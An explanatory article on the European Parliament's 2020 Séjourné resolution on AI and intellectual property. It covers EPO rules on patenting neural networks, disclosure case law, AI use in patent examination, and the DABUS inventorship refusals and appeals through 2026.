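# Stéphane Séjourné's European Parliament report on AI and intellectual property: patents and AI inventorship

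## What the report is and which patent rules it addresses

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a report by Stéphane Séjourné, a French member, on intellectual property rights and artificial intelligence. Parliament held that mathematics and software are not patentable in themselves, but that an AI invention with a technical purpose can be. It warned that some AI systems may be too complex to describe as fully as patent law requires, and it insisted that AI must not replace human review in decisions on whether to grant a right. It also wanted the law to protect technical creations that AI systems generate, but opposed giving the systems legal personality (the capacity to hold legal rights and duties).

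Séjourné's report is an own-initiative report, not a law. In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, and Parliament amends and adopts it together with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. In an own-initiative report, a parliamentary committee makes recommendations on a subject without a Commission proposal before it. If the full Parliament votes for the text, it becomes a resolution, which the Commission may act on but is not required to.

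On intellectual property, Parliament only gave its opinion, though it could have formally requested a legislative proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission must give reasons if it declines such a request. Parliament made such requests on the same day in two companion texts, on the ethics of AI and on civil liability for it, which the Council of the EU (2020) lists next to Séjourné's. The resolution on intellectual property is therefore in the C series of the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), which is for information and notices, rather than the L series, which is for legislation. The International Trademark Association (INTA), a trade body, had lobbied for some of the provisions. INTA's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) also describes the text as non-binding, a set of political recommendations for the AI bill that the Commission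 was then preparing.

### From the draft to the vote

Séjourné, a member of the liberal group Renew Europe, was the rapporteur for the Committee on Legal Affairs, which meant he wrote the draft and then had to find a majority for it. The procedure file at Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work, shows that six other political groups each appointed a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the text and that three other committees (internal market, transport, culture) sent opinions. The European Commission's *Stéphane Séjourné* now lists him as executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy, with EU intellectual property policy among his duties, and La Lettre's *Commission vice-president's team helps shape EU trade response to China* (2026) still had him in that post in November 2026.

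The committee published his draft on 24 April 2020 and discussed it on 12 May, according to the law firm CMS in *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*. A total of 312 amendments followed across all the committees involved. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)* reproduces the six that Séjourné himself tabled on 27 May, most of which concerned patents. In one, he targeted "patent assertion entities", firms that make and sell nothing and buy patents in order to sue on them, and he wanted the Commission to reassess its guidance on enforcing patents with such firms in mind.

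The committee tabled its report on 2 October, and the full chamber adopted the resolution on 20 October by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions, according to the English summary in the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020). Parltrack lists separate votes on only two paragraphs, 9 and 18, and neither deals with what can be patented or who can be an inventor. Members seem to have settled any disagreements over patents in committee.

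The adopted text, whose Dutch version is the European Parliament's *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020), has 23 numbered paragraphs, up from 17 in the draft. Patents come up mainly in paragraphs 11 to 16, where Parliament mostly recalls, notes or points things out. It makes few requests there, and those are addressed to the Commission.

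Séjourné's criticism of patent assertion entities survived only in a milder form. A recital calls for strong safeguards against abuse of the patent system, and paragraph 20 asks the Commission to protect European firms from possible abusive litigation, but neither names patent assertion entities. In paragraph 21, Parliament observed that companies were patenting AI heavily in the transport sector, and feared that the resulting lawsuits could harm the whole sector and even affect road safety unless the EU legislated soon.

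Séjourné wrote the report partly because of a gap in the Commission's plans. On 19 February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy options ahead of any bill. Séjourné's draft, reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2020) in *AI and IP frameworks in the EU*, said that the protection of intellectual property "does not seem to have been addressed". In October Parliament stated more firmly that the Commission had not considered the matter, despite its crucial importance, and called for an impact assessment. Five weeks after the vote, the Commission published *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of copyright and patent protection for what people produce with the help of AI. Researchers must have been working on it well before Parliament voted.

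### What a patent gives and what it demands

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the countries the patent covers, for up to 20 years from the filing date. It does not entitle the owner to use the invention, because doing so might infringe someone else's patent.

In return for this right, the applicant must pay fees and explain the invention well enough for others to carry it out. The patent office publishes the explanation, normally 18 months after filing, and anyone may use what the patent describes once it expires. An inventor can instead keep the invention secret, but then has no claim against a competitor who works it out independently.

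Séjourné's explanatory statement to the draft describes patentable inventions as products that offer a new technical solution to a technical problem. That is roughly right, but processes are patentable too, and they matter a good deal for AI because a way of training or using a model is a process. Under European rules, the invention must also be new, involve an inventive step, and be capable of industrial application. An invention involves an inventive step if it was not obvious to a skilled person who knew everything already public in the field.

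Paragraph 12 of the resolution gets the list of patentability conditions slightly wrong. It lists "not obvious" and "inventive step" separately, although they are the same condition, and omits industrial application. Séjourné's draft made the same mistake. The mistake has no legal effect because Parliament was describing rules that it does not make.

### Why Parliament cannot change the rules

The rules come from the European Patent Convention (EPC), a 1973 treaty that is separate from EU law. The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications and grants patents under that treaty. It is part of the European Patent Organisation, which has 39 member states according to the EPO (2026). These include all 27 EU members as well as countries such as Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The EPO is not an EU agency. It answers to an Administrative Council of delegates from the member states,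 where Members of the European Parliament have no vote.

Amending the treaty normally takes a conference of all those states. However, the Administrative Council can change most of the EPC's substantive rules by unanimous vote to bring them into line with EU patent legislation. It did something similar after the EU adopted a directive on biotechnological inventions in 1998, when it wrote the directive's main provisions into the EPC's implementing regulations, which rank below the treaty. The EU can therefore influence what the EPO does, but it has to pass a directive or a regulation to do so, not just a resolution.

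The EU has its own patent in a sense, the Unitary Patent. The EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time* describes how, since June 2023, the owner of a European patent has been able to obtain protection across 18 EU states with a single request. This applies only after the patent is granted, and the EPO still decides whether to grant it under the EPC. The Unitary Patent was not yet available in October 2020, so Parliament was using the term loosely when it wrote of protecting "the Union's patent system".

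The resolution's closing paragraph directs it to the Council, the Commission, and the governments and parliaments of the member states, but not to the EPO. Those governments have delegates on the EPO's Administrative Council, so any of them could have raised the ideas there, though they had no obligation to.

Four parts of the EPC bear on the questions that Séjourné raised:

- Article 52 sets out what counts as a patentable invention. Inventions in every field of technology can qualify, but mathematical methods and computer programs claimed "as such" cannot.
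- Article 60(1) gives the right to a European patent to the inventor or to the inventor's successor in title, for example a company that has bought the right.
- Article 81 obliges the applicant to designate the inventor and, if the applicant is someone else, to state how the applicant came by the right. Rule 19 specifies the contents of that designation, which in early 2020 included the inventor's family name, given names and full address.
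- Article 83 obliges the applicant to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out.

The EPO pointed out in comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, that nothing in the EPC rules out a patent because of how, or by whom, an invention was generated. An invention is therefore not excluded merely because an AI system made it. The difficulty comes from Articles 60 and 81, which presuppose an inventor whom the applicant can name and from whom the right to the patent can pass.

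Article 52 is the only one of these provisions that Parliament cited by number. It mentioned the duty to describe an invention fully, and it listed inventorship among the problems that AI-generated creations raise, but it did not tie either to an article. It also did not mention DABUS, the AI system named as inventor in two applications that the EPO had refused in January 2020. Parliament therefore did not itself compare its resolution with that refusal, though the two texts deal with the same problem and appeared in the same year.

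### How many AI patents applicants were seeking

In the explanatory statement, Séjourné based his case for urgency partly on the growth in applications to the EPO for "core AI" technologies, meaning inventions directly related to the operation of AI. These rose from 396 in 2010 to 1,264 in 2017. He called this more than a tripling in a decade, but it took seven years, so growth was faster than he described, at about 18% a year. He also noted that applicants were filing more in some countries outside the EU. Parliament did not include the figures in the resolution, which says only that offices were granting a growing number of AI-related patents.

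Mondaq's *Patenting artificial intelligence at the European Patent Office* reports that core AI applications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2014. If that article and Séjourné used the same count, most of the rise had happened by 2014, and filings grew slowly over the next three years. The article also puts applications related to AI in a broad sense at around 6,000 in 2014, several times the core figure Séjourné gave for any year, so the count depends heavily on how AI is defined.

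AI patent filings at the EPO were still rising in 2025. According to the EPO's *Insight into computer technology and artificial intelligence (AI)*, the annual total passed 2,000 for the first time in 2023 and grew by 10.6% in 2024. The EPO's *Insight into computer technologies* gives growth of 9.5% for 2025 but no total. These figures imply at least about 2,400 AI filings in 2025, a little over 1% of the 201,974 applications the office received that year. According to a press release distributed by EIN Presswire (2026), applicants from the United States accounted for 799 of the AI filings, up from 632 the year before.

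The EPO's newer figure of 2,400 AI filings in 2025 can't be compared with Séjourné's 1,264 for 2017 to measure growth, because the two series count different things. The newer one covers neural networks and other computing modelled on biology, along with machine learning, pattern recognition, and image and video recognition. Its AI filings began to exceed a few hundred a year only in 2018, and the 2025 level was 24 times that of a decade earlier, which implies about 100 applications in 2015. Séjourné's series already had 396 in 2010. Both counts rise steeply, so he was right that applicants wanted more AI patents every year.

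## What an AI patent application must show, and who should judge it

An applicant for any of these AI patents must first get past the exclusion of mathematics and software claimed "as such". A neural network is mathematical because it multiplies and adds numbers, and training adjusts some of those numbers until the network's outputs match known examples. In recital G of the resolution, the European Parliament classed the models and algorithms behind AI as mathematical methods, so they depend on the allowance in paragraph 11 for inventions with a technical purpose. This position was not new. Recital G stays close to the EPO's own wording, and Parliament listed the EPO's November 2019 examination guidelines among the texts it had taken into account.

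### Two hurdles, two neural networks

The EPO (2022) teaches that an application must clear two hurdles. The first, a low one, is whether there is an invention at all. An application clears it if the claim, the statement that defines what the patent would cover, includes any technical means. The EPO's *3.3 Mathematical methods* gives the example of a claim to a Fast Fourier Transform of abstract data, a standard calculation for splitting a signal into frequencies. The claim fails because it mentions no machine, but it would pass this hurdle if it included a computer. The guidelines have emphasized this point more since April 2025, though according to Boult's *Updates to EPO guidelines relating to artificial intelligence* the guidance has not fundamentally changed.

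The second test is whether the invention is new and involves an inventive step. The examiner counts only the features that help solve a technical problem, and most of the difficulty for AI arises at this stage. The EPO's *3.3.1 Artificial intelligence and machine learning* treats using a neural network to identify irregular heartbeats as a technical contribution, but does not regard classifying texts solely by their content as a technical purpose in itself.

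Suppose one company claims a heart monitor that uses a network to detect irregular heartbeats, and another claims a computer that uses a network to sort documents by subject. Both pass the first test, because a heart monitor and a computer are technical devices. Suppose also that the network is the only new feature in each claim. Detecting irregular heartbeats is a technical purpose, so the examiner takes the heart monitor's network into account and asks whether using it there would have been obvious to a skilled person. The company may still lose on that question.

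The document sorter classifies texts purely by content, which the EPO regards as a linguistic purpose, not a technical one. The examiner therefore ignores the network, however accurately it sorts, and is left with an ordinary computer, which is not inventive. The EPO takes the same view of classifying abstract data records when the applicant gives no technical use for the result, even if the algorithm has valuable mathematical properties such as robustness.

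Whether the training counts also depends on the purpose. The heart monitor company can rely on how it assembled its training data and trained the network if those steps help to detect the irregular beats. A better network is not enough without a stated use. Mondaq's *Neural network patentability before the European Patent Office* describes appeal T 702/20, in which the applicant had devised a new neural network structure. The appeal board treated the structure as pure mathematics. It did not rule out that a network could solve a technical problem, but said that the applicant would usually have to specify the training data and the technical task.

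Parliament confused the two hurdles in paragraph 11, which says that if an invention is a technical device or a method that uses technical means, its purpose as a whole is technical. Under the EPO's rule, the *subject matter* of such a claim is technical, which clears only the first hurdle. Read literally, Parliament's wording would give the document sorter a technical purpose just because it runs on a computer, and the EPO holds the opposite. The error was already in Séjourné's draft.

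### How the patentability clause changed

Séjourné's draft, which barnoldlaw reproduces, was more restrictive of AI patents than he seems to have intended. Recital J treated AI as software and ruled out patents on it "except under Article 52(3)" of the EPC. But Article 52(3) limits the exclusion to programs and mathematics claimed as such, and leaves everything else open to patenting. The recital reverses this by treating the article as a narrow exception to a general ban.

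He corrected this a month later. His amendment 35, which Parltrack records, reversed the rule and the exception by stating that AI technologies "may be protected by patents", except for computer programs or mathematical methods claimed as such. Paragraph 7 of the draft had excluded mathematical methods "unless they constitute inventions of a technical nature". A mathematical method is never itself a technical invention, but it can be used in one, and his amendment 87 reworded the paragraph accordingly. The new wording reached paragraph 11 of the resolution nearly intact.

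Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party and one of the shadow rapporteurs, by contrast wanted tighter limits on AI patents. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that he wanted recital H to state that AI technologies, being mathematical methods, are "not subject to patent protection". Séjourné had concluded at the end of paragraph 7 that AI innovations are patentable if they meet the criteria, and Breyer proposed changing this to "only if" they do.

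Parliament's text gave Breyer and Séjourné each part of what they wanted. Recital G contains Breyer's inference that AI is mathematics and therefore unpatentable, but the qualifier "as such" removes most of its force. The recital also says that mathematical methods and programs can be protected as part of an AI system that helps to produce a "further technical effect", the EPO's term for an effect beyond the normal running of a program on a computer. Parliament dropped Séjourné's conclusion that AI innovations are patentable from paragraph 11, which makes patentability conditional on the usual criteria. In recital G, it also asked for a thorough assessment of the effects of such patents, a caution that was in neither the draft nor Séjourné's amendments.

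Séjourné was less successful with amendment 141, in which he accused patent assertion entities of suing innovative companies, including small ones, to extract high settlement fees. The milder line on abusive litigation is in paragraph 20, which is mainly about the Commission's aims in international negotiations. Even that paragraph's main demand, for "balanced and innovation-driven" protection, is in Breyer's words, whereas Séjourné's draft had asked for the highest level of protection. Recital E's general call for safeguards did come from Séjourné's amendment 17, but it was easy to agree to because it included no named target or request to anyone.

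### Describing a trained model

An engineer can rebuild a gearbox from a good drawing, but a trained neural network has no equivalent drawing, because the numbers that determine its behaviour come from training and nobody designs them. *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property law* describes the result as a "black box" whose developers know what data went in and what result came out, but not how the system got from one to the other.

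In paragraph 12, Parliament warned that complex reasoning could make some AI technologies hard to describe in full. Séjourné wrote in the explanatory statement to the draft that it may also make it harder for examiners to check whether an invention complies with the rules.

However, Article 83 requires an applicant to tell a skilled person how to make a network that works, not to explain why the network gives the answers it does. In *Shedding light on the black box*, Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl divide a developer's choices into the model, the training data and procedure, and the accompanying settings. An applicant can write all of these down without understanding the finished network, and can leave out whatever is standard in the field because a skilled person can fill it in.

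In paragraph 7, Parliament also noted that a system that keeps learning after release may recalibrate itself after every input, so that some information given in advance no longer describes it. The paragraph concerns the assessment of AI applications in general and does not mention patents, but the same problem arises with patents because an applicant may not add new technical content to a patent application after filing it. The problem is probably smaller than it looks, because a skilled person can reproduce the invention if the applicant describes the starting model and the rule by which it updates itself, even though no two copies will stay identical for long.

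### A blood-pressure monitor without its data

In *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF) 12-05-2020* (2020), one of the EPO's Boards of Appeal, which hear challenges to the office's decisions, rejected an application for not fully describing the training. The decision came on 12 May 2020, the same day the Legal Affairs Committee discussed Séjourné's draft.

The applicant, the Austrian research company ARC Seibersdorf, claimed a way of measuring how much blood the heart pumps without putting an instrument near it. A device records the blood-pressure curve at the periphery of the body, a neural network converts the curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, and a computer calculates the heart's output from that. According to Maucher Jenkins' *The misunderstood classic*, the description suggested a fully connected network with several layers. But ARC Seibersdorf wrote only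 that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, so that the network would not become too specialised.

The board found that this was not enough, because ARC Seibersdorf had not explained which input data would be suitable or supplied even one suitable data set. A skilled person therefore could not repeat the training or carry out the invention.

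The missing data was also why the board found no inventive step. ARC Seibersdorf argued that the network gave a precise reading because it allowed for the way pressure waves resonate between the aorta and the periphery. The board was not convinced, because neither the claim nor the description gave any details of training that would make the network do this. Without that advantage, the network was just an alternative to a known method, and researchers had already published a neural network for the same conversion in 2001.

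T 161/18 became a standard citation on AI disclosure, but the board heard no argument against its disclosure objection. The examiners had refused the application only for lack of inventive step. The board raised the disclosure objection itself, and the applicant, ARC Seibersdorf, did not answer it and asked for a decision on the file. A fuller defence might have established that a skilled person knew where to find suitable measurements.

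### The position in 2026

Later applicants failed in similar ways. Ortlieb and colleagues review T 1669/21, on wear in furnace linings, where the patent called the model a "neural network" but gave no structure or training method. In T 606/21, on predicting the paths of vehicles, a network was supposed to measure how similar two paths were but received only one of them as input. Google failed in T 1425/21 with a method for training a small model to copy a larger one, because it had not indicated which structures suited which models or what accuracy to expect. These applicants lost because they left out things that a developer has to decide, not because their AI's reasoning was too complex to describe, which was the difficulty Parliament had foreseen.

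In 2025, Hitachi Zosen Inova tried to use these cases as a checklist when it opposed a patent owned by Ebara, a Japanese company. The patent was for a device that estimates the composition of waste in a pit from camera images. Incinerator operators want to know the composition because wet or bulky waste burns differently. Hitachi Zosen Inova argued that Ebara had not met the requirements set by T 161/18 and T 1669/21.

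In *T 0048/24*, decided on 13 November 2025, the EPO board refused to treat those cases as setting general requirements. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields, and held that there are "no special requirements and no general rules" for whether an applicant has disclosed enough about a model and its training. It found the reasoning in T 161/18 too thin to yield general criteria, and the gaps in T 1669/21 specific to that patent.

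Ebara lost its patent anyway. It had claimed the use of any "data of" an image to obtain any "value representing composition". That value could be anything from a rough label of high, medium or low calorific value to a flammability index in steps of 1%. The patent contained no worked example with a particular input, a particular output, a trained model and a measured accuracy. About five weeks before the decision, Ebara submitted one, with sample images, statistics on the training data and test results. The board agreed that the example showed one way of making the invention work. But its details were not in the patent or in common knowledge, and one way would not have been enough for so broad a claim. The reason, according to the EPO's *Abstract on Article 083 EPC for the decision T0048/24 of 13.11.2025*, was that a skilled person would have needed a comprehensive research programme to work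 through the possible combinations of data, models and outputs.

In 2026, the same rule applies to AI as to any other technology. The applicant must enable a skilled person to carry out the invention across the whole breadth of the claim without undue effort, and the detail required depends on how much the applicant claims. A worked example is not compulsory, but Ebara would have been much better off if its patent had included one and limited the claim to the three labels. One board's decision does not bind another, so other boards could still be stricter on AI. They have few decisions to draw on so far, since Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2025* found few interesting appeal decisions on AI that year.

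### Secrecy as the alternative

Companies often want to keep secret the details a board wants to see, and the patent office publishes the application. The law firm CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels* discusses T 48/24 as a guide to how much an applicant has to reveal. A company that relies on secrecy instead risks reverse engineering, because trade secret law generally allows a competitor to study a lawfully bought product to find out how it works.

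Parliament was aware of the problem but did not say what to do about it. Séjourné's draft had noted that reverse engineering is an exception to trade secret protection and might cause problems for AI. Breyer proposed calling it an exception to copyright in programs and to trade secrets "that are of core importance for innovation and for research". His sentence is ambiguous, but given his other amendments he probably meant that the exceptions were important. Paragraph 12 of the adopted text uses almost the same words to call the protections important, and says that reverse engineering presents "legal challenges".

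Parliament's one practical request in paragraph 12 was that the Commission study how to test products adequately, for example module by module, without exposing trade secrets or making easily copied products public. This would help a regulator check whether a system is safe, since an inspector could examine one component without the company publishing the whole design. It would not help a patent applicant, who must disclose the invention to the public in exchange for the patent.

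### Who examines the application

Parliament accepted in paragraph 16 that AI can process large amounts of data about earlier technology and existing rights, but held that it may not replace case-by-case human review when an office grants a right or someone determines liability for infringement. Séjourné's draft already had the basic rule. The adopted text added the case-by-case requirement and a reason for human review, which was to protect the quality and fairness of decisions. In it, Parliament also asked for safeguards such as human oversight built into the design of the system.

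The EPO, which Parliament cannot instruct, has adopted much the same rule. Its AI policy of February 2025 commits it to having humans make final decisions and states that AI-generated information "does not replace human judgment" (EPO, 2025). The EPO also calls itself "AI-friendly" and expects that AI could automate considerable parts of the search for earlier technology.

At an EPO conference, speakers traced how the office would handle an application for SeqPilot, a fictional AI-driven DNA sequencer. According to a report of the event, *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?*, AI groups possible earlier documents before an examiner reads the file. It also suggests the application's technical classes, which largely determine which examiners receive it. Three examiners then work on the case together. epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* adds that examiners check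 every search report and written opinion before it leaves the office.

If the applicant for SeqPilot ended up at a hearing, AI might prepare the minutes. Slides the EPO (2025) presented in December describe a trial of this, which began in May 2025 and leaves examiners responsible for the result. They also show software that generates search terms from an application, and a classification tool that links its suggestions to the evidence for them. Those links provide some of the transparency Parliament wanted. The EPO also planned a trial for early 2026 in which AI would draft parts of examiners' letters to applicants. Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the office's guidelines, in force since 1 April, adds information about its own use of AI.

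On paper, then, the EPO does what Parliament asked. But an examiner can only compare SeqPilot with the documents the search finds. If the software puts the application in the wrong class or ranks the decisive document too low, three conscientious examiners may grant a patent for something that already exists, even though humans made the decision. The EPO's policy is also less strict here than its general principles suggest. Its list of high-risk uses, for which it requires activity logs and designs that allow effective human oversight, includes recruitment and the marking of professional exams but not the search or examination of patent applications.

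In slides on classification, the EPO Staff Committee objected to a plan to save the equivalent of 80 full-time jobs. It accepted that AI suggestions are useful for discovering neighbouring fields, but warned that a model is limited to what it has learned and that new technology needs new categories. The committee argued that if people classify only 10% of new documents, that may be too little to keep training the model, and that classifiers who review fewer than about 700 files a year lose the experience they need to correct it. The committee has an interest in the outcome because it represents staff whose jobs are at stake, but the EPO could test the claim by having experienced classifiers recheck a random sample of the AI's work.

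## The European Patent Office's refusal of the DABUS applications

The EPO refused the two DABUS applications because it held that an inventor has to be a human being. Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, had entered his own AI system on the form for naming the inventor. The EPO's examiners had not yet ruled on whether the inventions were new or well enough described.

### Two applications without a human inventor

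Thaler filed EP 18 275 163 on 17 October 2018 and EP 18 275 174 on 7 November. The October application is for a food container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges repeat at smaller and smaller scales. The pits and bulges let containers lock together, make the wall easier to grip and help it transfer heat faster. The November application is for an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in an irregular, fractal rhythm.

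He left the inventor field empty in both applications. The EPO gave him sixteen months from filing to complete it, according to the decision on the container application, which the blog DP Patent Law (2020) reproduces. On 24 July 2019 he entered "DABUS", short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, and claimed the right to the patent as the machine's employer. Nine days later he changed his claim to successor in title, on the ground that he owned the machine.

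Thaler could have named himself as the inventor, probably without objection. But he wanted a test case, and brought it with the Artificial Inventor Project, a group of patent attorneys led by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. In *Patent*, the group accepts that others had claimed AI-generated inventions before, but says Thaler was the first to disclose the AI's role when applying.

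The EPO's Receiving Section, which checks whether applications are formally in order, heard Thaler's side on 25 November 2019 and refused both applications that day. It issued its reasons on 27 January 2020.

### Thaler's arguments and the EPO's answers

Thaler argued that an applicant is supposed to name whoever actually devised the invention, so naming a human would be false. He said it would also mislead the public and might be an offence in some countries. When the EPO objected that a designation must give a family name and given names, he replied that some people have only one name.

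The Receiving Section held that a thing's name is not equivalent to a person's name, because a person's name helps them exercise their rights and things have no rights. The EPC gives inventors several rights, including the right to be named in the published patent and the right to the patent itself, which they can transfer. Holding these rights requires legal personality. Non-humans such as companies can have legal personality, but only through legislation or settled case law, and the EPO found neither for AI.

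Under Rule 19(2) of the EPC's implementing regulations, the EPO does not verify that the named inventor made the invention. It publishes the name, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can go to a national court. That remedy works when an applicant leaves out a human colleague, who has a reason to sue. It does little about the falsehood that Thaler described, because if a machine had invented something alone, no colleague would have lost anything.

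Thaler also argued that a formal rule could not exclude a whole class of inventions. None of the EPC's conditions for patentability requires a human inventor, and he said the EPO would be adding that requirement if it refused every application that truthfully named a machine.

The Receiving Section answered that the designation of the inventor and patentability are separate questions. It checks the form first, and a refusal at that stage doesn't imply that the invention is unpatentable. This is procedurally correct, since even an invention that deserves a patent won't get one if the applicant doesn't pay the fees. But an applicant with the money can pay a fee, while on Thaler's account no truthful designation would have satisfied the EPO. The appeal board later took this difficulty more seriously.

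Abbott's broadest argument was about the purpose of patents. In *Intervention for the Second Session of the WIPO Conversation on AI* (2020), he accepted that a machine has no use for a patent, but said that the people who build, own and use the machine do. He argued that if they cannot patent what it produces, they have less reason to develop it and more reason to keep its output secret. He also thought it unfair to human inventors to let someone who merely asks an AI to solve a problem take the same credit as they do.

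The Receiving Section barely engaged with the argument about incentives. It was applying a treaty whose drafters had consistently described the inventor as a person. They had mentioned the possibility that companies could be inventors, but left it out of the final text. The EPO had also consulted its member states in 2018 and 2019, and most reported that an inventor had to be human. Abbott could still be right about incentives, but this history explains why he needed to persuade legislators rather than a department that checks whether applications meet formal requirements.

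Even if the EPO had accepted DABUS as an inventor, Thaler would still have had to show how he acquired the right to the patent. The Receiving Section held that a machine cannot be an employee, because it cannot be party to an employment contract, and that it cannot transfer a right it does not have. Thaler himself had conceded in a document accompanying the form that machines "do not have legal personality or independent rights and cannot own property".

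Thaler compared DABUS to children, who cannot always give legally valid consent on their own. The EPO replied that children have rights, which their parents can exercise for them. The Artificial Inventor Project prefers to compare Thaler to the owner of a tree, who also owns its fruit. The EPO accepted that the owner of an AI system may own its output under national law, but treated inventorship as a separate matter. Owning the machine did not make Thaler an inventor or an inventor's successor under Article 60(1).

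### The appeal

Thaler appealed, and the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal dismissed both appeals on 21 December 2021. *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) contains the Board's reasoning on the container, and *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021) reaches the same result on the light.

Thaler's main request was still that the EPO accept DABUS as the inventor. The board cited two English dictionaries that define an inventor as a person, and saw no sign that the EPC uses the word differently. Since Article 60(1) gives the inventor a right, the inventor must be someone who can hold one. The board also rejected the idea that the public has a right to know who invented something. An inventor may ask the EPO to leave his or her name out of the publication, which would be hard to explain if the public had such a right.

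In September 2021 he had added a fallback, known as an auxiliary request, in which he named no inventor. He stated that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he had the right to the patent as its owner and creator. This request came closer to succeeding because the board agreed that the duty to name an inventor exists to protect inventors, so it arguably does not apply where there is no human inventor.

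However, the board held that the other duty in Article 81, to state where the right to the patent came from, applies even if a device made the invention. The EPO checks only whether the statement describes one of the situations in Article 60(1), not whether it is true. For example, an applicant who states that they bought the right from the inventor does not have to prove the sale. Thaler's statement failed because owning DABUS would not make him an inventor's successor.

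Thaler then asked the board to refer two questions to the Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles disputed points of patent law. He wanted to know whether the duty to name an inventor applies to AI-generated inventions and, if so, how an applicant can meet it. The board refused because the answers would not have changed the result. It had already assumed in his favour that the duty might not apply, but he had still lost on the origin of the right.

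The board admitted that its reading could leave a gap. AI-generated inventions are arguably patentable under Article 52, but if no human invented them, nobody has a right to the patent under Article 60. The board considered waiving the statement of origin for such inventions, or accepting any statement, and decided against both. It thought legislators should choose the remedy, and it knew of no unrelated application in which the problem had arisen.

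The board also doubted that applicants had no way around the problem. It knew of no ruling that stopped someone who uses or owns an inventive machine from naming himself as inventor, and said he could explain the machine's role in the description. This was a practical solution, but the board did not say what a user or owner must have done to qualify as the inventor. Owning a machine gave Thaler no right as a successor, and it is hard to see why ownership alone should make him an inventor.

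Thaler won one procedural point. The Receiving Section had refused the container application in November 2019, although he had until 17 February 2020 to correct the form. The EPO's President argued that Thaler had given up the remaining time by saying at the hearing that he had nothing to add. The board disagreed, but let the refusal stand because he had kept naming DABUS on appeal and evidently would not have changed this by the February deadline.

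### Thaler names himself

On 20 December 2021, the day before the board's hearing, Thaler filed a divisional application for the container, which is a new application that covers material from an earlier one and keeps the earlier filing date. The board issued its written reasons on 5 July 2022, according to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 6 July 2022 on decision J 8/20* (2022). About seven weeks later, Thaler proposed himself as inventor "by virtue of being the owner" of DABUS. His side called the board's remark about users and owners a path forward in the Artificial Inventor Project's *European Patent Office Legal Board of Appeal Issues Decision in J08/20 DABUS*.

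By December 2023 Thaler was naming himself as the inventor on the form without qualification, but he attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The examiners refused the application on 25 November 2024. The EPO (2024) explained that the form and the addendum contradicted each other, so it could not tell whom he was designating. For the same reason, it rejected a softer version of the addendum, which said Thaler "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention.

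The examiners raised other objections but never had to decide them. The application does not explain how to calculate the "fractal profile", and it states that the wall will not be purely fractal. Two containers that are supposed to have the same shape look different in the drawings. The examiners also saw no technical advantage over a container in an earlier patent application. Abbott had written in December 2019 that the EPO and the UK patent office had found the applications patentable, as far as they could tell before publication, but the examiners later took a much less favourable view of the container.

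Thaler appealed again, and a technical board dismissed the case on 5 February 2026 in the EPO's *T 0528/25* (2026). The board held that an applicant can in principle name a human inventor for an invention developed using AI. It reasoned that developing an invention with AI "also requires some human input or influence", so it should be possible to find a person who contributed to the result. On this point the decision goes further than those of 2021, in which the earlier board said only that it knew of nothing to stop a user or owner from naming himself as inventor.

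That reasoning would close the gap the earlier board had admitted, but the 2026 board gave no evidence for its premise. "Some human input" could mean months of work on a problem or a single vague instruction, and the board expressly declined to say how much is enough. It also did not need the premise to decide the case, since Thaler lost because his statements contradicted each other.

The board also wrote that the EPC requires a "legally capable person" as inventor. Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) suggests that the phrase could one day cover an AI agent, if national law gave it legal capacity. The words "legally capable" seem weak support for that reading, because in the same passage the board refers to identifying "natural persons" as the inventors.

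In January 2026 Thaler had offered a form that gave only his name. The board refused to consider it because it came too late. The examiners' chairman had invited him twice in 2024 to file a new request, and he had declined both times. The board did not decide whether the new form would have solved the problem, but it probably would have, since the EPO does not verify the name and would have had no contradiction to object to. An applicant may therefore mention that AI helped, but should not state that the AI made the invention.

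### Did DABUS invent anything?

Thaler's opponents also doubted that DABUS had invented the container or the light. IPKat's *The first AI inventor* (August 2019) complained that Thaler had published no standard tests of his system and that nobody had explained in what form DABUS delivered its idea to the patent attorneys. The article also found it suspicious that a food container and an emergency light, which have little else in common, both relied on fractals.

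The blog compared DABUS to a genetically modified mouse, which nobody names as the inventor of the new therapeutic antibodies it produces. The blog also said that Thaler undermined his own case by claiming to own whatever DABUS invents. This second point is weaker, because companies own most patents without inventing anything, though they get their rights from human inventors.

Thaler described how the system works in an interview, IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023). DABUS consists of many small neural networks that store memories and link into chains, each of which represents an idea and its consequences. When a chain reaches a memory that matters to the system, the system strengthens the whole chain. Random disturbance dissolves the other chains. Thaler said that he gave DABUS no prompts, that it was the "sole creator", and that humans only corrected it occasionally, as a parent would.

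The most detailed criticism relies on Thaler's own writing. George and Walsh point out in *Can AI invent?* that he gave the system a fairly small set of starting concepts, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". They also quote a 2021 article in which he credited the container largely to a process involving "reward signalling by a mentor for concepts having significance to humans". The mentor was a person who encouraged promising ideas and cut off others.

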